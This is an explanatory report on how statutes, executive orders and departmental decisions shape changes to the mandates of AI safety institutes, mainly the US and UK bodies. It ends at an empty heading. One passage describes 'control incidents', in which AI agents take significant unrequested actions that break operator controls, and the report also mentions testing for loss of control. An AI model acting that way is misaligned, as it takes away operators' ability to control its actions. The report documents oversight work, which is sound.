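# Statute or executive order: how the legal form of government AI safety institutes affects changes to their roles

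## What AI safety institutes do and the legal forms their mandates take

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a first wave and counts seven jurisdictions that had such a body, or something close to one, by the autumn of 2024. The UK body was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)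 in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

An AI safety institute's mandate is the set of tasks, powers and limits that its government has given it. AI capabilities change fast enough that a mandate can go out of date within a year or two and need revising. Who may revise it, and how quickly, depends partly on its legal form, meaning the kind of instrument that created the institute or assigned its tasks. A statute is a law that only another law can amend or repeal, while an executive order is a written direction from the US president to the executive branch that a later president can revoke at once. The first institutes, in London and Washington, were created by neither a statute nor an executive order.

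### Testing by consent

The main work of AI safety institutes is testing AI systems. Araujo and colleagues describe "safety evaluations", which test a system across many tasks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They group the institutes' other work under research, standards and cooperation. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), similarly lists evaluations, foundational research, and the exchange of information with companies, researchers and other governments. It set four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of a system.

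In May 2026, for example, the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

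The institute also writes guidance. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI, and "uplift" means how much a system adds to what a person could do without it. A month earlier, the institute and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes them. Institutes exchange information through bilateral agreements and an international network, which ten countries and the EU set up at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

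Most institutes cannot compel a company to do anything. The UK government said at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator", that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and that it would not certify any system as safe. Access to models depends on the developer's consent. Araujo and colleagues cite 2024 press reports that companies had failed to give the UK institute the access it wanted, which the institute denied. They suspect that companies cooperate partly because they fear stricter rules if they don't. The EU AI Office is the exception in their survey because it both tests models and regulates. When a government does stop a model, it uses a power that does not come from a voluntary testing agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research staff of the US Congress, mentions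 that the Trump administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Araujo and colleagues see the institutes' lack of powers as mostly an advantage because it has kept them small, expert and out of political fights, although they concede that an agency with both the expertise and the power to regulate might write better rules. A minister can set up an institute quickly and cheaply, without a new law, using money and staff the department already has, as long as the institute tests only what companies agree to hand over. Giving it the power to demand a model or forbid its release would normally require a statute.

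### The legal forms, from easiest to hardest to change

**Departmental decision.** A minister or secretary creates or changes a body under powers the department already holds. The UK institute is the standard example. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology presented its founding paper to Parliament, but Parliament passed no act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a preprint on weaknesses in AI governance, says the institute still "has no legislative basis". The founding paper provided for the institute to adjust its activities, within its general mission, as the field developed. The US institute was also created by a departmental decision, in its case by the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary still sets its direction. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, it said the institute had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the Secretary's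 directives and the White House's AI plan.

"Statute or executive order" leaves out institutes created by departmental decision. The omission matters because a secretary can rewrite such a decision without the president's signature, and a departmental body can outlive an executive order that gave it work.

**Executive order.** An executive order needs the president's signature, and a secretary alone cannot change it. None of the first-wave institutes was created by executive order, so the best example is the US institute's host, NIST, which has received tasks this way. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Secretary to prepare a plan for international work on AI standards, and NIST wrote it. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US institute continued because the departmental decision behind it was still in place. An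 executive order must also stay within existing law, and it can direct the spending only of money that Congress has already provided.

**Statute with delegated detail.** The legislature decides that a body or rule will exist and lets an official fill in and update some of the content. For example, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute for research on AI risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The delegation is clearest in the law's list of high-impact uses of AI, which ends with other areas "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", in the translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The government can therefore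 lengthen the list without a new vote. The Korean institute had already opened in November 2024, a month before the law passed, so this is also a case of codification, which means putting into statute a body that already exists by executive action.

A statute, the EU's AI Act, spells out the regulatory tasks of the EU AI Office. The Act lists the duties of developers of general-purpose models, which include providing technical documentation, evaluating their models, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. Changing such duties generally requires an amendment, which both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve.

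This ranking is rough, because one mandate can rest on several instruments at once. An institute might exist by a secretary's decision, carry out tasks from a presidential order and spend money from an annual budget law, and each instrument has its own procedure for change. Delegation complicates the ranking further, because a body can be very hard to abolish while an official can quickly rewrite its detailed tasks. It therefore helps to identify which instrument sets out each part of an institute's mandate.

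### Renaming, adding, moving, abolishing

People often run together changes that differ a good deal in difficulty and in effect.

Renaming alone does not change an institute's tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* notes that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. A day later NIST updated a topic page from 2017, which now has the heading *Super intelligence*.

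A new name can also come with new tasks, and outsiders may then disagree about how the institute's role has changed. The OECD's AI policy database entry on the UK institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the change from "Safety" to "Security" as a broadening of the mandate to include cyber threats. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes it as a narrowing from general AI safety to national security. The OECD's account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 founding paper, which already listed help with cyber crime among the first things to test for.

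Adding a task to an institute's role is usually easy. In February 2026 the US institute, another NIST laboratory and the National Science Foundation launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that can make decisions on their own. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes plans for research, guidance and requests for public input. This kind of work fits within a broad mission and takes no responsibilities from another agency.

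Moving a task is harder than adding one, because one body loses the task to another, and because skilled staff, computing equipment and companies' trust do not automatically move with the legal responsibility. Adding and moving are both forms of reassignment, since they change which body has which job. Abolition ends the body, and its tasks lapse unless someone else takes them over. A government can also abolish a task and keep the body, as happened with the unfinished parts of Executive Order 14110.

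Cyber capability shows why progress in AI forces such changes. During 2026, the ability of AI models to find and exploit software weaknesses became a main concern of testing. Governments then had to decide, as they had not in 2023, whether this testing belonged with a standards body or with a signals-intelligence agency, which intercepts communications and works with secret knowledge of such weaknesses. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the central decision to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a consulting role to NIST.

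Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a secret test keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the public, and many of the professionals who defend critical infrastructure, will know neither the threshold nor the results, and that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress. The US institute's own agreements already allowed classified testing, so the choice is not strictly between secret and open testing.

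### Speed, control and survival

Evidence cannot directly settle whether a statute or something looser suits an AI safety institute better, because a legal form can do well in one respect and badly in another. This broad question divides into three narrower ones.

Signing dates make executive action look like a faster way to revise a role than it is. Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies 60 days to design a testing process and a voluntary scheme for access to models. South Korea left about thirteen months between passing its AI law and bringing it into force, and the Stimson Center still judged the preparations insufficient. The two are hardly comparable, though, because the order instructed existing agencies while the Korean law set rules for a whole industry. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order relied on existing funds and left open what resources the technical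 work would need. A fair measure of speed would run from when the need is visible to when a body can do the new job.

A departmental body formally answers to its minister or secretary, but others can gain control in practice. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the US institute to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited those two men to co-manage the institute six months earlier. If the report, which relies on unnamed officials, is right, the White House gained a share in running the institute by invitation. Loose legal forms make this possible. They also make it as easy to revise an institute's role because a new minister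 dislikes the old policy as because a new capability has appeared.

*Does a role that is still needed survive?* The role matters more here than the institute, because an institute can keep its staff but lose its purpose, and a task can outlast the institute that performed it. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, certain tasks in the order of June 2026 resemble tasks in Executive Order 14110, which had been revoked more than sixteen months earlier. Some work therefore lost presidential backing and later regained a version of it. The work itself was probably interrupted less than that, because the US institute existed throughout and kept testing models. People can also disagree about whether a role is still needed. The briefing describes a shift from AI safety towards security between the two orders, and an official who thought the earlier safety work misguided would count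 its disappearance as an advantage of the looser legal form.

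## Legal analysis: who may change a mandate under US law, and by what steps

Every task that a US agency performs derives from an act of Congress, even when a secretary or a president assigned it. The Supreme Court has called agencies "creatures of statute" that have only the authority Congress gave them. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) relies on this principle throughout. The principle also applies to the US institute, which the Commerce Department could set up only because Congress had already given NIST work to do on measurement, standards and AI. The power to change a mandate therefore depends mostly on how precisely Congress said who should do the work.

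### What a secretary can rearrange

A provision known as the housekeeping statute lets the head of a department make rules for "the distribution and performance of its business". Many federal offices have little legal basis beyond this statute and the secretary's power to delegate work to subordinates. The Congressional Research Service cites the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which issues final decisions in whistleblower appeals although no statute created it. A federal appeals court upheld the board in *Willy v. Administrative Review Board* (2005), relying on the housekeeping statute and on a 1950 plan that let the Labor Secretary delegate functions.

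The US institute needs less legal support than that board, because it makes no decisions that bind anyone outside government. Its legal basis is the NIST Act, which authorises the Commerce Secretary, acting mainly through NIST's director, to carry out the agency's functions. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added AI to those functions. Under that law, NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI and develop and update a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and its director *may* support research on measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy. Congress wrote these provisions before the institute existed, and they do not oblige NIST to test companies' models before release. A Commerce Secretary can therefore expand, shrink or close the institute on their own authority, but cannot cancel the risk framework.

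Courts have stopped department heads who departed from the wording of a statute. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the law allowed the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General whom he had specially designated, to seek a wiretap order, but the Attorney General had designated his executive assistant. The Supreme Court ruled that the law confined the power to the positions it listed, and that courts must suppress the wiretap evidence if a defendant properly asks. In *Halverson v. Slater* (1997), a statute let the Transportation Secretary delegate certain duties to the Coast Guard, but he delegated them to another body under his supervision. An appeals court held that by naming the Coast Guard, Congress had excluded everyone else.

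Because of these cases, it matters which official a bill names. If Congress tells "the Secretary of Commerce" to test AI models, the Secretary can usually choose which Commerce office does it and change that choice later. If Congress tells "the Director of NIST" to do it, another Commerce bureau probably cannot take over the duty without a new law.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order must rest on power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional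 because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it.

Courts now mostly use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends heavily on circumstances.
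- The president's power is weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had set other procedures for seizing property and Truman had not used them.

The legal test gives fairly clear answers about AI testing at the extremes. An order telling NIST to test models that companies volunteer falls within work Congress has authorised in general terms, whereas an order giving the Defense Department a duty that Congress assigned to NIST by name conflicts with a statute. Even the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents and is generally sympathetic to their power, has said that a president cannot move a bureau's statutory duties to another Cabinet department without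 an act of Congress. National security may complicate this, since presidents have constitutional powers over defence and diplomacy, and cyber testing involves both.

A president has much more freedom when Congress gives a function to "the President". Section 301 of title 3 of the US Code lets him assign such a function to a department head or any other Senate-confirmed official, and take it back at any time, so a new administration can move it to a different department on its first day in office. Presidents have used this power, for example, to have the Treasury run economic sanctions.

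Power over companies also usually has to come from Congress. The Defense Production Act, for example, allows presidents to set priorities among contracts and allocate materials for national defence. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Executive Order 14110 relied on it to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Without such a statute, an order that forced a developer to hand over a model would be much harder to defend in court. An order also cannot supply money, because the Constitution leaves that power to Congress.

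President Kennedy set the procedure for issuing executive orders in a 1962 order. An agency or the White House writes a draft and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects comments from other agencies. The Office of Legal Counsel then checks the draft's legality, and the president decides whether to sign. Richards reports that drafts commonly go through at least three rounds of comments. However, a president faces no legal penalty for skipping these steps, and the *New York Times* reported that President Trump signed his first travel ban in 2017 with little or no legal review. An order can therefore take a day or many weeks, depending on how much the White House cares about the agencies' objections.

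Each time the presidency changes party, the new president can reverse rules made by executive order. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. President Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, President George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in 2009. An order does not lapse when the president who issued it leaves office, so it can last for decades if no later president objects to it.

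Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund the work. It seldom cancels orders, because the president can veto the bill. Congress can also strengthen an order's legal basis after it is issued. In *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947), the Supreme Court found that Congress had accepted a reorganisation made by executive order when it passed a spending law recognising the change. By the same reasoning, a spending law that named the US institute might help defeat a claim that the institute had no legal basis, though it would not stop a later secretary from closing the institute.

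### Changing a statute

To change a statute, a member of Congress introduces a bill, one or more committees consider it, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

The time Congress takes to pass a law varies widely. The National AI Initiative Act began as a House bill in March 2020 and became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that included it. That was quick for a law on a new subject, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Spending bills can move faster. The *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) became law on 23 January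 2026, 17 days after a House committee chairman introduced it. It was still almost four months late, since the budget year it funded had started the previous October.

Most bills never pass, so a sponsor who wants to revise an AI institute's duties has good reason to attach the change to a defence or spending bill, but must then accept that bill's timetable.

### The shortcut presidents had until 1984

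For much of the twentieth century, presidents had a quicker way to move functions between agencies. Under reorganisation authority, which Congress first granted in 1932, the president sent Congress a plan that took effect unless Congress objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) explains that this required a change's opponents to assemble votes, rather than its supporters, as with an ordinary bill. From 1949, either chamber could reject a plan on its own through a legislative veto, which is a power to reject an executive action without passing a law.

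Presidents submitted more than 100 reorganization plans between 1932 and 1980, and most took effect. Many made minor changes inside a single agency, but President Nixon used a plan in 1970 to set up the Environmental Protection Agency, and President Carter used one in 1978 to set up the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Congress granted the authority only temporarily, let it lapse several times, and tended to narrow it on renewal. Congress refused President Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 request for broad authority and in 1939 passed a version that exempted independent agencies, as the Wilson Center's *Obama's Reorganization Plan Faces Long Odds* recounts. From 1971 each plan could deal with only one subject, and from 1977 no plan could abolish an enforcement function or a programme that a statute had created.

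The Supreme Court ended the arrangement in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. It ruled that Congress cannot change legal rights and duties outside the legislature unless both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. A one-chamber veto meets neither requirement. Congress worried that the ruling put every earlier reorganisation in doubt, so in 1984 it passed a law ratifying all the plans that had taken effect. Congress also rewrote the president's reorganisation authority to require both chambers to approve a plan, under rules that limited debate. This version lasted about two months, and no president used it.

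Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all asked for the power back and failed to get it. At a Senate hearing on Obama's request, the committee's senior Republican pointed out that Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security and reformed the intelligence agencies by ordinary legislation. An administration official replied that the homeland security law had answered a crisis and did not show that Congress could reorganise the government in normal times. Similarly, Congress might act quickly after a serious AI incident but may take a long time to update an institute whose tasks gradually go out of date.

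The latest attempt is the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would let a plan abolish statutory programmes and whole departments, which the 1984 version forbids. Senator Lee's office, which promotes the Senate version, argues that the power would let plans pass without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need because of the filibuster. House Oversight Democrats object to this because it would let a president and a narrow majority remove agencies and protections that past Congresses created. The bill would also forbid any plan that increases the number of federal employees or total spending, so it would suit a president who wanted to move or abolish AI testing better than one who wanted to expand it.

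The House bill's progress shows how slow the ordinary route can be. A committee approved it 23 to 20 in March 2025, about six weeks after its introduction, but it did not reach the House calendar until 27 January 2026, the latest action listed on wtfvote.us' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* page. The bill would revive the authority only until 31 December 2026.

### Control through the budget

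Congress can influence a body it did not create by deciding how the host agency may spend money. The US institute gets its funds through NIST's research account. *Public Law 119–74* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the spending law for the year to September 2026, put about $1.25 billion into that account. It reserved $405 million of this for specific outside projects and barred NIST from moving that money to anything else. The paragraph funding the account does not mention the institute.

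The institute's share appears in an explanatory statement that accompanies the law. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking site, reports that the statement set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which up to $10 million could go through the institute. Such an instruction has less legal force than the statute's text. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that agencies generally have discretion over how to divide a lump sum. Congress can remove that discretion, as it did elsewhere in the same law by requiring NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, to follow the tables in the explanatory statement. For the institute, Congress set only a ceiling, and only in the statement. The Commerce Department could probably spend less on the institute without breaking the law, but this would annoy the committees that write the department's next budget.

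Spending laws also contain riders, which are conditions on how agencies may use the money. Section 505 is the main rider on reorganisations in the annual Commerce, Justice and Science acts. The 2024 version required agencies to give the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days' notice before spending money to reorganise or rename an office. The 2026 law applies the section 505 procedure in many places, for example by barring the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from restructuring its workforce until it has notified the committees. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 law also requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and bars them from reorganising activities except as the law provides.

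Notice gives the committees time to object, but under *Chadha*, Congress cannot give a committee a legal veto. A secretary who has given notice can go ahead over the committees' objections if no other law forbids it. Many secretaries prefer not to, since the same committees decide next year's budget.

Funding can also lag behind a new mandate. In budget slides from June 2026, NIST (2026) planned to raise the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 budget year. That year began in October without a new spending law. Congress instead passed a stopgap that kept funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, and by late November the Senate had passed none of the twelve regular spending bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The law firm's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) adds that the White House was preparing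 for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027. The institute may therefore spend half the year or more on roughly its old budget, even if the Secretary or the president gives it new tasks.

### Whether a statute protected agencies in 2025

The strongest precedent for statutory protection is *American Federation of Government Employees v. Phillips* (1973), in which a federal district court in Washington blocked President Nixon's attempt to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency. Nixon had asked for no money for the agency in his next budget, and its head had told grant recipients to start winding down. But Congress had required the agency to run its grant programmes until June 1975, and the current year's money had not run out. The court held that the agency's head had no power to end a programme that Congress had ordered to continue.

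Conservative and progressive lawyers both accept the basic rule. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* says that a president may abolish an office he established but may not reorganise the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress. The progressive Constitutional Accountability Center argued in a court brief that the authority to restructure and abolish agencies belongs to Congress (CAC, 2025). Some defenders of presidential power disagree. An explainer on the history site Bunk says that the "unitary executive theory" gives the president complete constitutional power to remove officials throughout the executive branch, and that bolder versions go further.

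Statutes gave agencies much less protection in 2025 than this rule suggests. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had been established in statute since 1998. Early in 2025 the administration dismissed or suspended most of USAID's staff and cancelled most of its programmes. In March a federal judge in Maryland found that the way officials had dismantled the agency probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. On 1 July the State Department took over what was left of USAID, although Congress had passed no law abolishing it.

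The Department of Education, which Congress created in 1979, kept its name and its Secretary but lost about half its staff. A judge in Boston ordered the department to reinstate the workers it was laying off. In July 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order in *McMahon v. New York* without explaining why, and three justices dissented. In November the department announced agreements for the Labor Department and three other departments to run many of its programmes, while it kept formal responsibility for them. Supporters can argue that such agreements leave each statutory duty where Congress put it, while critics can answer that handing the staff work to other departments in effect moves the duty too.

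The broadest case concerned Executive Order 14210 of February 2025, which required agencies across the government to plan large layoffs. Unions and cities sued, and a judge in San Francisco stopped the plans. On 8 July 2025, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court let the planning resume because it considered the order itself probably lawful. It expressed no view on whether any particular agency's plan was legal. The decision left open the main question of how many staff a president can remove before an agency can no longer do what a statute requires.

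Some challenges to individual plans succeeded, at least for a time. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would merge five offices into a new Administration for a Healthy America. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reorganization of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) examines this and other changes. That July a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked parts of the department's wider reorganisation. But by the end of 2025 the Supreme Court had not issued a full ruling on the merits in the USAID, Education or mass-layoff disputes. Its interim orders had already let the government make changes that would be hard to reverse later, since dismissed staff take other jobs.

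Congress protected staff more directly that autumn. According to LegiList's summary, a funding bill, H.R. 5371, barred agencies from using federal money for layoffs until 30 January 2026 and cancelled some layoffs they had already made. The protection was clear and took effect immediately, but it lasted less than three months.

A court challenge to a change in a testing institute's role would face an extra difficulty, because whoever sues must have standing, meaning that the change has directly harmed them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this requirement may explain why courts have rarely tested the limits of reorganisation powers. In 2025, grant recipients and dismissed workers could point to lost money or jobs. If NIST stopped testing AI models, the companies that develop them might have little harm to claim, and a member of the public who felt less safe would probably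 lack standing.

### Moving cyber testing out of NIST

Suppose a government decides to move the testing of AI models for cyber capability from NIST to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The times below are rough estimates based on the cases above, and they assume that no court blocks the move.

If the task rests on a departmental decision, the Commerce Secretary can end it at NIST in a day but cannot order the Defense Department to take it on. The two secretaries have to agree, or the president has to decide, and the Defense Department needs its own legal authority for the work. Commerce may also have to notify the appropriations committees, which would add about two weeks. The formal steps might take a month in total. When Congress funds one body to perform a function, the executive branch generally cannot transfer that money to another body, so NIST's funding would not move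 with the task. The new testers would also need their own agreements with AI developers, so several months could pass before they matched NIST's earlier work.

If the task rests on an executive order, the president has to sign a new order to change it. The change would take about three months, allowing a few weeks for drafting and comments and then the 60 days that Executive Order 14409 gave agencies to design a testing process. An executive order makes the task a little safer from a change of mind at the Commerce Department. Revoking the order would not by itself end testing at NIST, just as revoking Executive Order 14110 did not.

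If a statute requires NIST to test models for cyber capability, fully transferring that duty to another agency requires a new law. The National AI Initiative Act took almost ten months to pass with the help of a defence bill, and a contested change could easily take two years or fail. The administration would have quicker options that stop short of a transfer. A statute that requires NIST to run tests does not normally forbid the Defense Department to run similar ones, so the president could order a second programme within weeks and let NIST's shrink. NIST could also pay a Defense Department laboratory to do the testing, under a law that lets agencies buy services from each other. Either way, NIST would still be legally responsible for the tests, and members of Congress could demand to know why it was doing so few.

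The estimate for a statute would be completely different if Congress gave the task to "the President". He could then assign it to the Commerce Secretary one year and the Defense Secretary the next without new legislation, though someone in government would still have a legal duty to carry it out.

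## Theory: why legislators fix mandates and when flexibility is worth more

A statute can stretch a reorganization from a month to years, and the legislators who pass it often want that delay. Since the 1980s, political scientists and economists have developed theories to explain why. Most of these theories describe how politicians pursue their own goals, so a prediction that Congress will fix a mandate in law is not evidence that it should.

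### Protection against future opponents

Terry Moe, an American political scientist, starts from the fact that nobody owns public authority. A group that wins power can create an agency, but its opponents may control that agency after the next election. Moe assumes that groups foresee this and care what the agency will do in the long run. They therefore write its powers, procedures and staffing rules into law, even where looser terms would let it work better. Moe calls these decisions structural choice.

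The winners rarely have enough votes to write the law alone, so they must compromise with people who want the agency to fail. According to graduate students' reading notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, Moe expects opponents to look for chances "to impose structures of their own that will inhibit the agency's performance". Presidents, in turn, want the agency to follow their own priorities. Moe predicts that agencies will be hard to change and often clumsy, and that their first design will matter more than later adjustments.

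By this reasoning, members of Congress who wanted AI testing to continue under a president who opposed it would list the required tests in a statute and make the director of NIST explicitly responsible for them. Members who distrusted the institute would ask for limits in return, such as a ban on testing without a company's consent. Both the list and the limits would then be hard to update.

*Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* tests a related theory on 141 US agencies that Congress created between 1879 and 1988. The theory is that the coalition that passes a law tries to make later changes difficult for its successors, and tries harder when it expects to lose control. The study measured that expectation through conflict between president and Congress, conflict between coalitions, electoral turnover and one-party dominance, and found that these conditions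 significantly influenced agency design. This is good evidence that legislators think about their successors. But the sample excludes bodies that a secretary created, like the US institute, and a design meant to prevent later changes may not prevent them.

Moe's argument also assumes that the protection will last. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) questions this assumption, citing the closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, and studies that found agencies closing at more than trivial rates. The argument further assumes that a group knows which structure will serve its interests. That is doubtful for AI testing, where a list of required tests might miss the most serious danger three years later.

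In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe criticises theorists who treat institutions mainly as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone, because some people can impose institutions that harm others. An institution can therefore last without being good, and a fixed mandate may protect a role that a later majority has good reason to drop.

### A promise that people can rely on

The economist Murray Horn reaches a similar prediction in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) by starting from the people who benefit from a law. He treats legislation as an exchange in which legislators receive support now and their constituents receive most of the benefits later. Constituents who look ahead will offer less support for a programme that the next government can easily cancel, so legislators gain by making it durable.

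Hawke, in *Binding successors*, a review of the book, says that much of the argument rests on a distinction between the "enacting coalition", which passes the law, and the "incumbent coalition", which holds power later. The enacting coalition faces four kinds of cost, which *Murray Horn Revisited* lists:

- the time and effort of agreeing on the law's details, including the effort that private interests later spend on taking part in its administration
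- uncertainty about whether the law will last
- uncertainty about whether officials will carry it out as intended
- uncertainty about who will gain and who will pay

Reducing one cost can increase another. Independence, for example, protects an agency from later politicians but also makes it harder for the enacting coalition to correct officials who ignore its wishes. Horn predicts that legislators will choose the form of agency with the lowest total cost. He uses the same reasoning to explain civil service rules such as secure tenure.

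An AI safety institute depends on people and companies that put in effort now for a later return. A researcher may give up a higher salary in industry to build a testing programme, and a company may set up secure procedures for sharing unreleased models. Both have less reason to do so if a new secretary could end the work within a day. A company might also trust a legal duty to keep its secrets more than a promise from an official who may soon leave.

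Companies have let the US institute test their models under a departmental decision, which suggests that cooperation does not require a statute. They may have done so partly because they feared stricter rules, and nobody knows how much more they would have shared with a more permanent body. Horn's argument applies best to the terms people rely on, such as confidentiality, job security and the institute's continued existence, and gives little reason to fix the list of tests.

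A statute also reassures people less if it is easy to repeal. In New Zealand, where Horn and Hawke worked, a government with a majority in the single-chamber parliament can repeal a law much more easily than the US Congress can.

### Delegation to people who know more

In their 1999 book, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details of a policy itself or leave them to an agency. They assume that the agency knows more than Congress about what a policy will do but may have different goals. Their two main predictions are that legislators leave more to the executive when they are less certain about policy, and less when they disagree with the officials who would decide.

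A simple model shows how these predictions interact. Suppose that the outcome equals the chosen policy plus a shock that averages zero, and that Congress's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its goal. If Congress fixes the policy at its goal in advance, its average loss is the variance of the shock, σ². An agency that observes the shock would offset it and bring the outcome to the agency's own goal. If that goal is a distance *b* from Congress's, the loss to Congress from full delegation is *b*². Delegation is therefore better for Congress when *b* is smaller than σ.

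AI testing probably combines a large σ with a large *b*, in which case the theory gives no answer until someone measures both. The relevant disagreement also includes any with future officials, since the delegation may outlast the current secretary. A Congress that trusts today's Commerce Secretary might still write a narrow mandate because it does not know who will come next.

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, agree that more conflict with officials gives politicians more reason to write detailed laws. Their theory also helps explain why some legislatures don't write them. Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan* lists the main conditions under which legislators delegate more: they lack the capacity to write detailed laws, they have other ways of controlling officials, or, in presidential systems, the two chambers disagree. Huber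 and Shipan measured detail by counting the words in European labour laws and in US states' laws on managed care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Length is a crude measure, because a long law can still leave the important decision to an official.

The theory suggests that Congress will often write loose AI mandates even when it distrusts the executive, because few members or staff could draft a good test for cyber capability. The permissive wording of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because AI testing was much less controversial then.

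Other models complicate the predictions:

- The political scientist Kathleen Bawn pointed out that independence has a price. An independent agency can use more of its knowledge, but legislators become less sure what it will do with it, as Wikisum summarises her argument.
- Craig Volden's model, also in Wikisum's notes, allows for the president's veto. Presidents fight to keep powers that Congress has already delegated, so a Congress that regrets a delegation may be unable to take it back.
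- Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that both main predictions can fail when the world has only a limited number of possible conditions.
- In a model of how governments regulate firms, Kundu finds that the effect of greater uncertainty on officials' discretion depends on how that uncertainty is reduced.

These results make it unsafe to argue that AI is uncertain and that Congress should therefore delegate.

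### When the world changes and the statute stays the same

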